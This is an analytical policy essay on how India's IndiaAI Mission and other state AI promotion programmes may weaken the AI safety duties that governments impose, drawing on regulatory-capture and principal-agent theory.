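# How National AI Promotion Missions Shape the Safety Obligations Governments Impose

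## Government AI programmes and the safety duties that accompany them

Many governments now run programmes to build up a national artificial intelligence (AI) industry. They also decide which safety duties that industry must meet, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents afterwards. Officials who do both jobs have to weigh speed against caution, and promoting the industry may weaken their regulation of it.

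On 30 January 2025 India's minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the government's IndiaAI Mission had lined up 18,693 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models) and would subsidise 40 per cent of the cost of using them. He also invited Indian firms to apply for grants and equity investment to build their own models. He announced an AI Safety Institute on the same occasion, according to the government's official release, Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). An AI safety institute is a public body that tests and studies AI models, usually without power to compel access to them or to stop a release. India's began inside the mission, which "incubated" it, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). A year later Prime Minister Narendra Modi called it the country's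 dedicated mechanism for safe and responsible deployment, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026).

The people whose job is to find faults in Indian AI models work within the organisation that must get those models built. This may be reasonable, since a new institute needs a host and the mission had a budget and access to chips, both of which safety research needs. The arrangement could also make an unwelcome test result harder to publish, though the organisation chart alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

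### What a promotion mission contains

A *promotion mission* is a government programme to grow a national AI industry or speed up the adoption of AI, with funding, targets and a responsible body. One example is the IndiaAI Mission. The government approved a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time) for it in March 2024, and a business division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs it.

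Computing capacity is the most visible part of the mission. By March 2026 it offered start-ups and academics 38,231 GPUs at about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar, according to the news agency IANS (2026). The eventual target is 100,000. Private cloud companies supply the chips (Jio Platforms and Tata Communications were among the first bidders) and the state pays part of the user's bill, so the scheme both subsidises AI developers and brings business to data-centre firms. By August 2026 the government had approved subsidised computing for 237 projects and chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

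Other governments rely more on procurement or adoption targets. The Pentagon has offered contracts worth $200 million to AI companies including Google and xAI, as the campaign group Privacy International notes in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target for AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027. Giardini and Vaithyanathan (2025) point out in *Relevance of competition policy for AI innovation* that AI regulation concentrates on applications, while promotion extends further along the supply chain to energy, data centres and semiconductors.

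A state that runs an AI promotion mission can hold three roles at once. As *promoter*, it is responsible for growth, which it measures in chips installed and models launched. As *owner or customer*, it has interests in particular companies. Its shares lose value if a safety rule delays a product, and a department that has rebuilt its casework around one supplier's model cannot easily switch it off. As *regulator*, it sets and enforces duties on those same companies.

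Buying AI can lead a government to strengthen or soften the safety obligations it imposes. A large buyer can write safety terms into its contracts, and the US General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, vets the models on its staff platform against federal requirements. But OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to the US government for as little as $1, and Privacy International argues that such prices entrench the two companies as suppliers. That seems likely, but the prices do not establish that entrenched suppliers then get softer safety rules.

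### Four levels of safety obligation

A *safety obligation* is a duty on AI developers or deployers to prevent, test for, report or repair harm. These duties vary greatly in force, but they can be compared on a four-step scale. Two of the examples below concern frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

| Level | What the state has in place | Example |
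|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voluntary guidance | India's AI Governance Guidelines recommend audits, standards and risk frameworks that companies may adopt |
| 2 | Mandatory disclosure or incident reporting | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025): large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state |
| 3 | Mandatory testing or risk management | Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024): providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks |
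| 4 | A public power to restrict or stop a system | Article 93 of the same Act: the European Commission can request, on pain of a fine, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |

The scale assigns levels to individual rules rather than to countries, because one country can have both voluntary and binding rules. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the official summary of India's guidelines, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability, but it also lists binding rules from 2026 that set takedown deadlines for AI-generated content. The scale also measures only what the law requires, not whether it is enforced, so a reporting duty that officials enforce may protect people better than a testing duty that nobody checks.

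### Two kinds of capture

George Stigler, the economist who formalised the idea of regulatory capture in 1971, held that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI looks vulnerable to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources.

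*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter standard. It defines *regulatory capture* as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that a company gained from a rule is not enough, since it may have gained by accident or from a rule that serves everyone.

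In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission because he expected it to adopt the railroads' views in time. Scholars have since cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected, which does not prove that capture occurred.

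They also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new regime, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. A demanding safety rule can also be a product of capture, since firms in Stigler's account wanted regulation because it kept competitors out.

A government with a mission to promote AI can also bend its safety rules without the industry pressure assumed so far. In *capture within government*, the state's own promotional goals steer safety regulation, with or without industry pressure.

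Suppose a ministry drafts a rule requiring developers to test medical chatbots before release. The largest developer lobbies the minister and lends the ministry two lawyers, who remove the testing clause. If the clause served the public, this is regulatory capture. The ministry could also remove the clause without any company's involvement. Suppose it has promised the cabinet ten national models by December, and the head of its safety unit reports to the official who made that promise. That official deletes the clause because testing would delay three launches. This is capture within government. The published rule would be the same in both cases, but a register of lobbyists would reveal only the lobbying, and limits on officials taking industry jobs would not ease the pressure to meet the December deadline.

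Suppose, finally, that parliament debated the clause in public and voted to leave it out for three years so that rural clinics could have the chatbots sooner. The rule would be the same as before, but without any regulatory capture.

Telling these cases apart requires some measure of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for a regulator that administers a safety law, but less well for AI. India had no dedicated AI law when Giardini and Vaithyanathan described its approach in August 2025, so no AI statute specified how much safety its officials owed the public. A critic there has to use another standard, perhaps data protection law or ministers' own promises, and others will probably dispute the choice.

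### Rival explanations for light rules

A country may have kept its AI rules light, at level 1 or 2, for one or more of six reasons.

A government may impose light safety duties simply because it wants growth and the public agrees. India states this preference openly in its guidelines, which list "Innovation over Restraint" as one of seven principles. Such openness is evidence of deliberate policy, and the evidence is stronger if ministers explained the trade-off between growth and safety before they decided and applied it equally to companies in which the state has no stake. Public consent is harder to establish, and requires a parliamentary vote, an election fought partly on the issue, or a survey that asks people directly about the trade-off. The explanation is weaker if ministers promised binding rules and then quietly dropped them.

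Officials may also not know enough to write anything stricter. Almost all the experts work for the companies, and regulators cannot match their pay, according to *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila. If ignorance explains the light rules, there should also be unfilled technical posts and clumsy drafting, and the rules should tighten once specialists arrive. But ignorance is hard to separate from capture, because regulators who cannot check a company's claims come to depend on whatever data the company selects. Von Knebel calls this information capture. Panels of outside experts may not solve the problem, since industry can be overrepresented on them. Von Knebel cites the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and citizen surveillance.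 A useful check is whether independent advice was available and whether officials sought it.

A government may know what it wants from a foreign developer but lack the leverage to get it. India's dependence on foreign suppliers starts with hardware, since one country makes most of the world's GPUs, according to the ministry's Digital India site. Weak leverage should lead to light duties on foreign frontier developers and firmer ones on domestic firms, which need the state's money. Applicants for the IndiaAI Mission's model funding, for example, had to comply with data protection and IT law and plan against bias. If a government could add safety testing to such conditions but does not, weak leverage over foreign companies does not explain the omission.

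Governments may also keep rules light because they fear that a developer, or its home government, would respond to a strict rule by withholding its models. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quotes S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, as saying in July 2026 that the United States, once the loudest voice against AI regulation, now regulates access to certain frontier models. Krishnan took this as a sign that opinion has moved towards regulation, but a country that relies on American models could also see it as a sign that it might lose access. A documented threat followed by a softer rule, or an exemption that covers only foreign models, would suggest that this fear shapes policy. The explanation would be weaker if rules stayed just as light after good domestic substitutes appeared.

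Real uncertainty about the risk is perhaps the hardest explanation to test, because it is the most convenient excuse. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation, with safety as its main concern, within a month (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The reason is plausible, given the worldwide concern about AI and encryption at the time. But a government that is genuinely unsure funds tests, collects incident reports, sets a review date and acts on what it learns. Uncertainty can therefore explain why a country has no testing duty or stop power, but it is a poor explanation for having no reporting duty, since incident reports are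 one of the main ways a government would learn how large the risk is.

Capture, the sixth explanation, needs its own evidence, and weak evidence for the other five does not establish it. Showing capture by industry would mean meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, using drafts, meetings and dates to tie a company's efforts to a change in the rule. Evidence of capture within government would be internal papers in which a launch target overrides safety advice, or gentler treatment of companies in which the state holds shares than of similar companies in which it holds none. A disaster alone does not prove capture. People who see an oil spill or a financial crash tend to infer that capture must have caused it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, even though there is no agreed unit for measuring how captured a regulator is.

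### Kinds of evidence

No one kind of evidence can separate all six explanations. Formal models can show when a body with two jobs would neglect one of them, but not that any real ministry has done so. Case studies of India, the United Kingdom and the Gulf states can trace who decided what and in which order, but three cases cannot establish a general pattern. Comparisons across more countries can help test for one, but they group together states that differ in wealth, law and dependence on foreign technology. Lobbying and employment records document contact between companies and officials, but they rarely show its effect and they miss pressure that arises inside the state. Statistical studies of older regulators can use the kind of data that AI still lacks, but reliance on correlation is a persistent weakness of the field, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) acknowledge in *Detecting and Measuring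 Capture*. The histories of nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil and food come closest to a test, because governments split promotion from regulation in those industries and researchers can compare safety before and after. However, several of those splits followed disasters, which change much else besides how government is organised.

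## Theory: what happens when one body must both promote and regulate

An agency that must both promote an industry and keep it safe may neglect safety even if its officials are honest and no company lobbies them. The standard explanation comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which examines how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' scores in tests of basic skills will spend more time on those skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not cover. Incentive pay therefore encourages effort and also directs it toward work whose results can be measured and rewarded.

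The same reasoning applies to a minister and an AI agency. The minister can count chips and model launches, but cannot easily count the accidents that careful testing prevented.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency chooses how much effort to put into promotion, p, and into safety, s. It earns a reward of 1 for each unit of promotion and 0.5 for each unit of safety. The effort costs it

(p² + s²)/2 + g·p·s

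The squared terms make each extra unit of a task harder than the one before. The number g, between −1 and 1, describes how the two tasks affect each other. Work on one task makes the other harder when g is positive and easier when g is negative.

The agency adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. For promotion that point comes where p + g·s = 1, and for safety where s + g·p = 0.5. Solving the two equations together gives

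p = (1 − 0.5g)/(1 − g²) and s = (0.5 − g)/(1 − g²)

If the tasks compete at g = 0.5, then p = 0.75/0.75 = 1 and s = 0/0.75 = 0. The agency does no safety work because, with promotion at 1, the burden of starting it is 0.5 per unit of effort, which equals the reward. An agency with the same safety reward and no promotion job has p = 0 and s = 0.5, so splitting the agency in two raises safety effort from 0 to 0.5.

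If each task makes the other easier, with g = −0.5, then p = 1.25/0.75 = 1.67 and s = 1/0.75 = 1.33. A safety-only agency still chooses 0.5, because it has no promotion work to make its safety work easier. Splitting the agency therefore cuts safety by more than half.

| How the tasks interact | Combined agency: promotion | Combined agency: safety | Safety-only agency: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
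| No interaction (g = 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 |

A government could also keep the agency whole and change the rewards. At g = 0.5, raising the safety reward from 0.5 to 0.875 increases safety to 0.5, the same as in a safety-only agency, and reduces promotion from 1 to 0.75. If the government instead leaves the safety reward at 0.5 and cuts the promotion reward to match, the agency produces a third of a unit each of safety and promotion.

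Raising the safety reward only works if the government can observe safety well enough to reward it. If it cannot, the only lever left is the promotion reward, and Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how large that reward should be. Write B_p and B_s for what one more unit of promotion or safety is worth to the public. Assume that officials do some safety work anyway, out of professional pride. With the costs used above, the best reward for promotion is

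(B_p − g·B_s) / (1 + rσ²(1 − g²))

where r is the agency's dislike of risk and σ² is the error in measuring promotion. Suppose there is no such error and g = 0.5. If promotion and safety are each worth 1 to the public, the best reward for promotion is 0.5, half of what promotion is worth. If safety is worth 2, the best reward is zero, and the government should not reward promotion at all, however accurately it can count chips.

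### What g and the rewards mean in AI policy

The rewards stand for anything that helps or hurts the agency and its head, such as budgets, praise from the cabinet and the head's next job. They can change quickly. After a serious accident, the reward for safety may exceed the reward for promotion, and the agency would then shift its effort toward safety without any reorganisation.

The number g is harder to determine. It is positive if the same few engineers must split their time between helping start-ups and testing their models, or if a bad test result loses the agency goodwill it needs for the next launch. It is negative if engineers learn where a model fails by helping to build it, or if chips bought for start-ups are also used for safety tests.

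In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best rewards depend on how the tasks interact in the agent's own costs, not on how they interact in the benefits. So even if safe AI is good for business, as people often say, that does not make g negative. Public trust could make safety and growth go together for a country while promotion and regulation still compete for the same forty staff.

The sign of g may also differ between safety duties. Evaluating a model gives its developer useful information, so evaluation and promotion may well help each other. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model is less likely to help promotion. An agency could plausibly combine promotion with testing and still be the wrong body to hold the power to stop a system (level 4 on the scale of safety obligations).

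Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that the best way for an employer to divide many tasks between two identical workers is to give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. For AI this would mean a promotion body with targets and a safety body with a steady budget and no targets. But the proof assumes that all tasks compete equally for the worker's attention, so it doesn't show how to divide tasks that help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge this limit and add that an employer cannot always separate output from quality.

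### Neglect without capture

In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) applies this theory to American federal agencies. He argues that an agency will tend to neglect a goal if progress towards it is hard to measure and pursuing it interferes with a goal that is easier to measure. The US Forest Service, for example, had to produce timber and also protect wildlife. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which are often hard to find, and the service concentrated on timber for decades.

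The argument requires only that the legislature is unsure of the agency's aims and so rewards what it can see. It applies even if the agency is not captured and agrees with the legislature. An agency could avoid the problem by developing better measures of the neglected goal, but Biber found that the Forest Service was slow to do so, partly because of its staff's professional training and the way it brought in new recruits. AI safety institutes exist largely to develop such measures. On Biber's account, a promotion agency has less reason than an outside body to invest in developing them.

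Biber also questions whether the neglect is a fault. Congress asked for higher timber sales when it set the Forest Service's budget, so the service may have been doing what Congress wanted. The same could be true of an AI ministry whose parliament praises launches and never asks about tests.

Biber also considers remedies other than splitting an agency. Congress can take back a decision, as it did in the Wilderness Act of 1964, which reserved to Congress the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. It can also let a second agency comment on the first agency's decisions or veto them. A veto secures a minimum of protection more reliably than comments do, but it causes more litigation and delay. Biber thinks splitting has limited use because many goals cannot be separated. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would need a coordinator, which would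 face the same conflict as the original agency.

### Rival bodies and better information

Another argument for separation is that it can leave decision-makers better informed. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) showed that two partisan investigators can be cheaper and more thorough than one impartial investigator when their pay depends on the decision that follows.

Suppose a minister must decide whether to tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for tightening and for loosening. Searching for either kind costs 1 and has a one-in-four chance of success. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the rule stays as it is, as it would if both had failed. The minister can observe only the decision, not the effort behind it.

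A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the rule changes has little reason to investigate both sides, because a second discovery would cancel the first. If she must decide at the outset whether to do one investigation or two, she needs a bonus of at least 8 to do both. The rule changes with probability 0.375, so she expects to earn 3 for work that costs 2. If she found evidence on both sides, she would also be tempted to hide one of the findings. Two partisans, each of whom earns a bonus only if the rule moves her way, need about 5.33 each. Each wins with probability 0.1875, so their expected bonuses total 2, which just covers the cost of the work. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, found partisans cheaper than impartial agents even where pay can depend on the information they supply.

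For AI, this favours having a promotion ministry and a separate safety regulator argue their cases before a third party. The case is weaker for two units that report to the same minister if that minister has already promised a launch. The ministry and the regulator also need similar access to AI models, because the regulator cannot contradict a claim about a model that only the ministry has been allowed to examine.

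### How industry influence works

George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something that industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and money. Politicians can offer subsidies, barriers against new competitors and curbs on substitute products. A few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of users who each have a little at stake. AI companies could therefore oppose an expensive testing duty, or support one that their smaller rivals cannot afford.

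Stigler also thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject that inference, because a company can gain from a rule it did nothing to bring about. They give the example of the economist Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust rule once they had complied with it. Viscusi took this to mean that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. But public support, inertia or the difficulty of passing anything through Congress would also have kept the rule in place.

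Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), gave a more exact account of what a company gains from a captured agency. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency for information about a firm, and the firm can profit if the agency withholds it. Suppose an agency learns that a safety test takes two weeks, but the developer has told the legislature it takes six months. The agency's silence is worth 10 to the developer. Favours such as a future job are an inefficient way to reward the official, so perhaps only 5 of that reaches her. The legislature can get her to disclose what she knows by making disclosure worth more than 5 to her, or by writing rules that reduce what the developer gains from her silence.

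A promotion mission could strengthen both kinds of influence. It brings companies and officials together regularly, and it makes officials depend on the companies for good news to report. It also gives the government some bargaining power, because the government can withhold grants and cheap computing.

### Shared outlook and status

Officials can also come to favour an industry without getting anything from it. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or are in their social networks.

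The evidence for these tendencies comes mostly from experiments outside government. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random. In another experiment, players labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers of money, although the label was effectively random. Kwak adds an anecdote from banking. When staff of the new American consumer finance bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regular regulator.

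Officials who run an AI mission work alongside founders and engineers who often know more and earn far more than they do. If Kwak is right, these officials will tend to see a proposed test as the engineers do. A separate safety body might recruit different people. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts staff who already hold strong views about protecting the environment.

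All this is very hard to prove, as Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because regulatory decisions have many causes and nobody collects data on whose children go to school together. The experiments make the mechanism believable, but they do not show that it changed any particular rule.

### Can capture within government meet the standard of proof?

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires a defensible public interest, a policy shift away from that interest, and industry action behind the shift. Philip Wallach, in a review of their book, calls this "an exceptionally demanding definition". Carpenter and Moss accept that the case for capture is open to dispute even for their best candidate, the now-abolished Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the US airline industry.

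Capture is hard to identify in hindsight because, as Kwak points out, a bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad when officials chose it. Bank deregulation before the 2008 crisis now looks like capture, but there were plausible arguments at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper.

The standard refers to industry, but Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand and accept that other interests, such as unions or activists, can also capture regulation. A promotion ministry that weakens safety rules to meet its own launch target could therefore take the industry's place in the test. The test would still require a defensible public interest and a shift away from it, but three problems would remain.

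An elected minister, unlike a company, may have the right to decide how much safety the public should get. A critic would therefore have to show more than that the minister overruled the safety staff. The critic would have to show that the minister departed from something binding, such as a statute or a decision of parliament, or at least broke a public promise without telling anyone.

There may also be no shift to observe. If a ministry has both promoted and regulated AI from the start, the safety duties it imposes may have been light all along. The critic then needs another comparison, such as an earlier draft of the rule.

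The last problem is intent. In Biber's account, officials neglect safety because they spend their time on what gets rewarded, without setting out to weaken it. Such neglect can do as much harm as capture, but it would rightly fail the test for capture, which requires intent. Capture within government can meet an adapted standard if documents show that officials knowingly put a promotional goal ahead of a safety commitment they had no authority to set aside. Few cases are likely to produce such documents.

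### The case for keeping the jobs together

The main argument for a combined agency is that splitting it reduces safety whenever work on one task helps with the other, as in the worked example. In *Structured to Fail?*, Christopher Carrigan develops this argument by distinguishing goals from tasks. Two goals can conflict even when the daily work behind them overlaps. In his data on American agencies, combined regulators perform worse on average, but he argues that splitting them can be worse still.

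The US Federal Reserve is his opening example. In 2010 Congress considered whether the central bank should keep supervising banks as well as setting interest rates. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that supervision gave it expertise and data it needed for monetary policy and emergency lending. Critics answered that it might set interest rates to hide its own failures as a supervisor. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve and created a vice chair to take charge of it. It moved consumer protection to a bureau that sits formally inside the Federal Reserve but has its own director. The Federal Reserve's board does not review the bureau's rules or budget. Congress thus decided task by task what to separate, which seems more sensible than treating all regulation as one job.

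A similar argument for AI would be that people who can test an advanced model are scarce, and many of them want to work near large computers and the teams that build models. A small separate regulator might get neither the people nor the access. In Carrigan's formal model, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), having several missions harms an agency by blurring its priorities, but coordination becomes more important when that blurring is most damaging. The agencies that seem to need splitting most may therefore also lose the most from it.

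Separating promotion from regulation inside one organisation does not avoid the trade-off. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that ranking an agency's missions or separating them internally can lead staff to neglect some goals or fail to coordinate.

There is also a democratic argument for giving both jobs to one body. How much delay to accept for more safety is a political question, and voters can hold a single minister responsible for the answer, whereas two bodies can blame each other. This argument is strong when the minister makes the choice in public, but much weaker when a department makes it internally and nobody outside learns that there was a choice.

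Finally, a safety-only agency is biased too. In the worked example it chooses s = 0.5 however much its rules burden others, because it earns nothing for promotion. Delaying a useful medical model by a year also harms people, who may never know it. Lee (2019), a law professor, warns that agencies which put one "core mission" first will attend selectively to problems. The US Food and Drug Administration has to approve drugs quickly as well as safely, which is one attempt to make a safety agency take the harm of delay into account. Critics of nuclear regulation complain that nobody made the nuclear regulator do the same. Here the visibility of results can favour safety, because the news covers people harmed by a bad approval but not those harmed by a late one.

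### What each theory predicts

If promotion crowds out safety, the first tasks to suffer should be those nobody counts, such as following up incidents or retesting a model after an update. The agency may keep publishing guidelines and holding workshops. The neglect should worsen as a launch target approaches and appear even where companies do no lobbying. If an agency kept up its testing through its busiest months of promotion, that would be evidence against crowding out.

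Separating promotion from regulation should improve safety where the two jobs competed for the same staff and goodwill. Where the safety team relied on the promoter's chips, engineers or access to models, separation should reduce safety until the team has its own. Separation should also lead the regulator to disagree with the promoter in public more often and give parliament more evidence. If the regulator is too cautious, delays will grow without a matching fall in harm.

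If industry capture is at work, particular clauses should soften after particular companies press for it. Moving the regulator to another ministry may bring only temporary relief, because the companies can follow it there. If the cause is a shared outlook, the effect should be strongest where officials and developers work side by side, whether or not any money or jobs change hands. If the capture is within government, it should depend on the state's own stake, so safety duties should be lighter for companies that the state owns or funds than for similar private ones. Those duties should also loosen after ministers announce a target, even if the industry has asked for nothing. If light rules reflect an open political choice, a new government or a change in public opinion should be able to tighten them without reorganizing the regulator.

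## India: case evidence from the IndiaAI Mission

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has run the IndiaAI Mission since it began in March 2024, and also writes most of the country's rules on AI. Since then, the ministry has demanded government permission for untested models, dropped the demand, published advice against a separate AI law and then begun to prepare one. Because its policy changed while its two roles stayed the same, India can help test how far the dual role explains the rules.

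### March 2024: a permission rule and a promotion budget

On 1 March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory that required online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, and to label those models as possibly unreliable. About a week earlier, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, had said that Google's Gemini chatbot broke Indian law with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The permission requirement seems to have come from a dispute over political content at least as much as from concern about safety.

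Start-up founders protested at once. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the American AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that the permission rule applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the permission rule for everyone.

Companies asked for a change and got it within two weeks, which looks like industry influence. Calling it capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require showing that the original rule served the public, which is doubtful. The advisory did not define an unreliable model or explain how to apply for permission, and lawyers questioned whether MeitY had the power to require permission at all. Still, the ministry could have replaced the rule with a narrower testing duty for the largest models, but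 did not.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March, between the two advisories. Chandrasekhar had exempted start-ups three days earlier, but the government had been planning the mission since 2023, so the dates do not show whether the mission influenced his decision. The mission has seven components, according to *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, a notice on the prime minister's website, PMIndia. Six cover computing, models, datasets, applications, skills and finance for start-ups. The seventh, "Safe & Trusted AI", pays for technical tools, guidelines and checklists that developers can use to assess themselves.

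The safety component received about 20 crore rupees (roughly $2.5 million), or 0.2 per cent of the mission's budget, while computing received 4,563 crore. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because chips cost far more than researchers and safety researchers can use the mission's chips. The sum is still small for a programme meant to produce models for a whole country.

### What the state has at stake

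The cabinet originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs. By October 2026 the mission had more than 38,000, and the government expected the total to pass 50,000 with its latest tenders, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Suppliers receive nearly 115 rupees per GPU-hour, and users pay a little over half of that. Fourteen companies have won bids to supply the chips and are likely to offer capacity to global firms too, as Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported.

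The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has also promised to guarantee use of the chips for up to five years, in phases, to assure bidders of the chips' commercial value. The state would presumably bear some of the cost if the chips stood idle. It would then have a financial reason, as well as its political ones, to want Indian companies to keep training and running models.

The mission also takes shares in some of the companies it supports. In its first phase it chose four start-ups to build national models and offered to cover up to 25 per cent of their computing costs, with 40 per cent of the support given as grants and 60 per cent in return for shares. MeitY would therefore be setting safety rules for companies that the state partly owns.

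### The Guidelines of November 2025

The government released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. MeitY had appointed the drafting committee that July, under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Five of its eleven members came from MeitY or IndiaAI, including the mission's chief operating officer. The committee also had more than 2,500 public comments on an earlier draft to consider. Its instructions were to recommend a framework that "promotes innovation and adoption of AI in India" while reducing the risks, so promoting AI was already an aim before the committee began drafting.

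The full wording of the "Innovation over Restraint" principle is milder than its name: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Taken literally, the principle favours innovation only when the options are otherwise equal, so it does not justify accepting a more dangerous system for the sake of growth. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, however, the committee described growth, inclusive development, resilience and competitiveness as the "primary goal at this stage".

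The committee's advice to regulators matters more in practice. It recommends that they avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as mandatory approvals and licences, unless they consider them necessary. It also recommends that they choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves their aim and prioritise real and present harm. MeitY had demanded mandatory approval in March 2024 and then retreated, so the committee turned the ministry's retreat into general advice for every regulator.

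The committee also found that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It argued that existing law already covers many harms. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) that impersonate people, and the data protection act applies to developers who train models on personal data without consent. Neither example would require a developer to test a model before releasing it. But the committee found gaps, and recommended amending the Information Technology Act because its main category, the "intermediary" that carries other people's content, may not fit a system that generates its own.

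In the Guidelines, the committee did recommend requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors, and it expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured. But it wanted India to assess risk using evidence of actual harm, which it planned to collect through a national incident database. Organisations would report to the database voluntarily and without fear of penalties. Protection from penalties makes sense because people hide failures that will get them punished, but compulsory reporting could offer the same protection. If reporting stays voluntary and few organisations take part, the lack of evidence will make light rules look justified.

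### A dual mandate in writing

A *dual mandate* is a legal or practical duty on one public body both to promote an industry and to regulate it. The Guidelines explicitly give MeitY such a mandate, making it responsible for both encouraging the use of AI and guiding its regulation. The committee saw no conflict in this and described innovation and safety as "seemingly competing but in fact complementary".

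In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the two jobs can still compete for officials' time. But the committee identified one way they may help each other inside the ministry, since the mission has plenty of the computing power that safety evaluations need.

The AI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, sits under the mission. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and help companies with voluntary safety measures, while sector regulators kept the power to enforce. The committee asked for "adequate resources" and a dedicated secretariat for the institute, but did not propose a separate budget or the right to demand access to models or publish unwelcome results. The institute could therefore do excellent technical work and still need the mission's permission to publish findings that embarrass the mission.

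Defenders of the Guidelines argue that India chose this light approach on purpose. Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told Murali Krishnan (2025), in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, that India favours "self-regulation and voluntary measures" to give developers more freedom to innovate. Yash Shah, who runs a software company, compared the European Union's rules to airport security and India's to the quicker checks on a metro. He said a Bengaluru lender, for example, could deploy an AI model for approving loans sooner than it could in Europe. The speed is a real gain, but a biased model can do serious harm in loan decisions, and Shah's comparison does not address who would catch the bias. India's central bank could, since the Guidelines leave it in charge of AI in finance.

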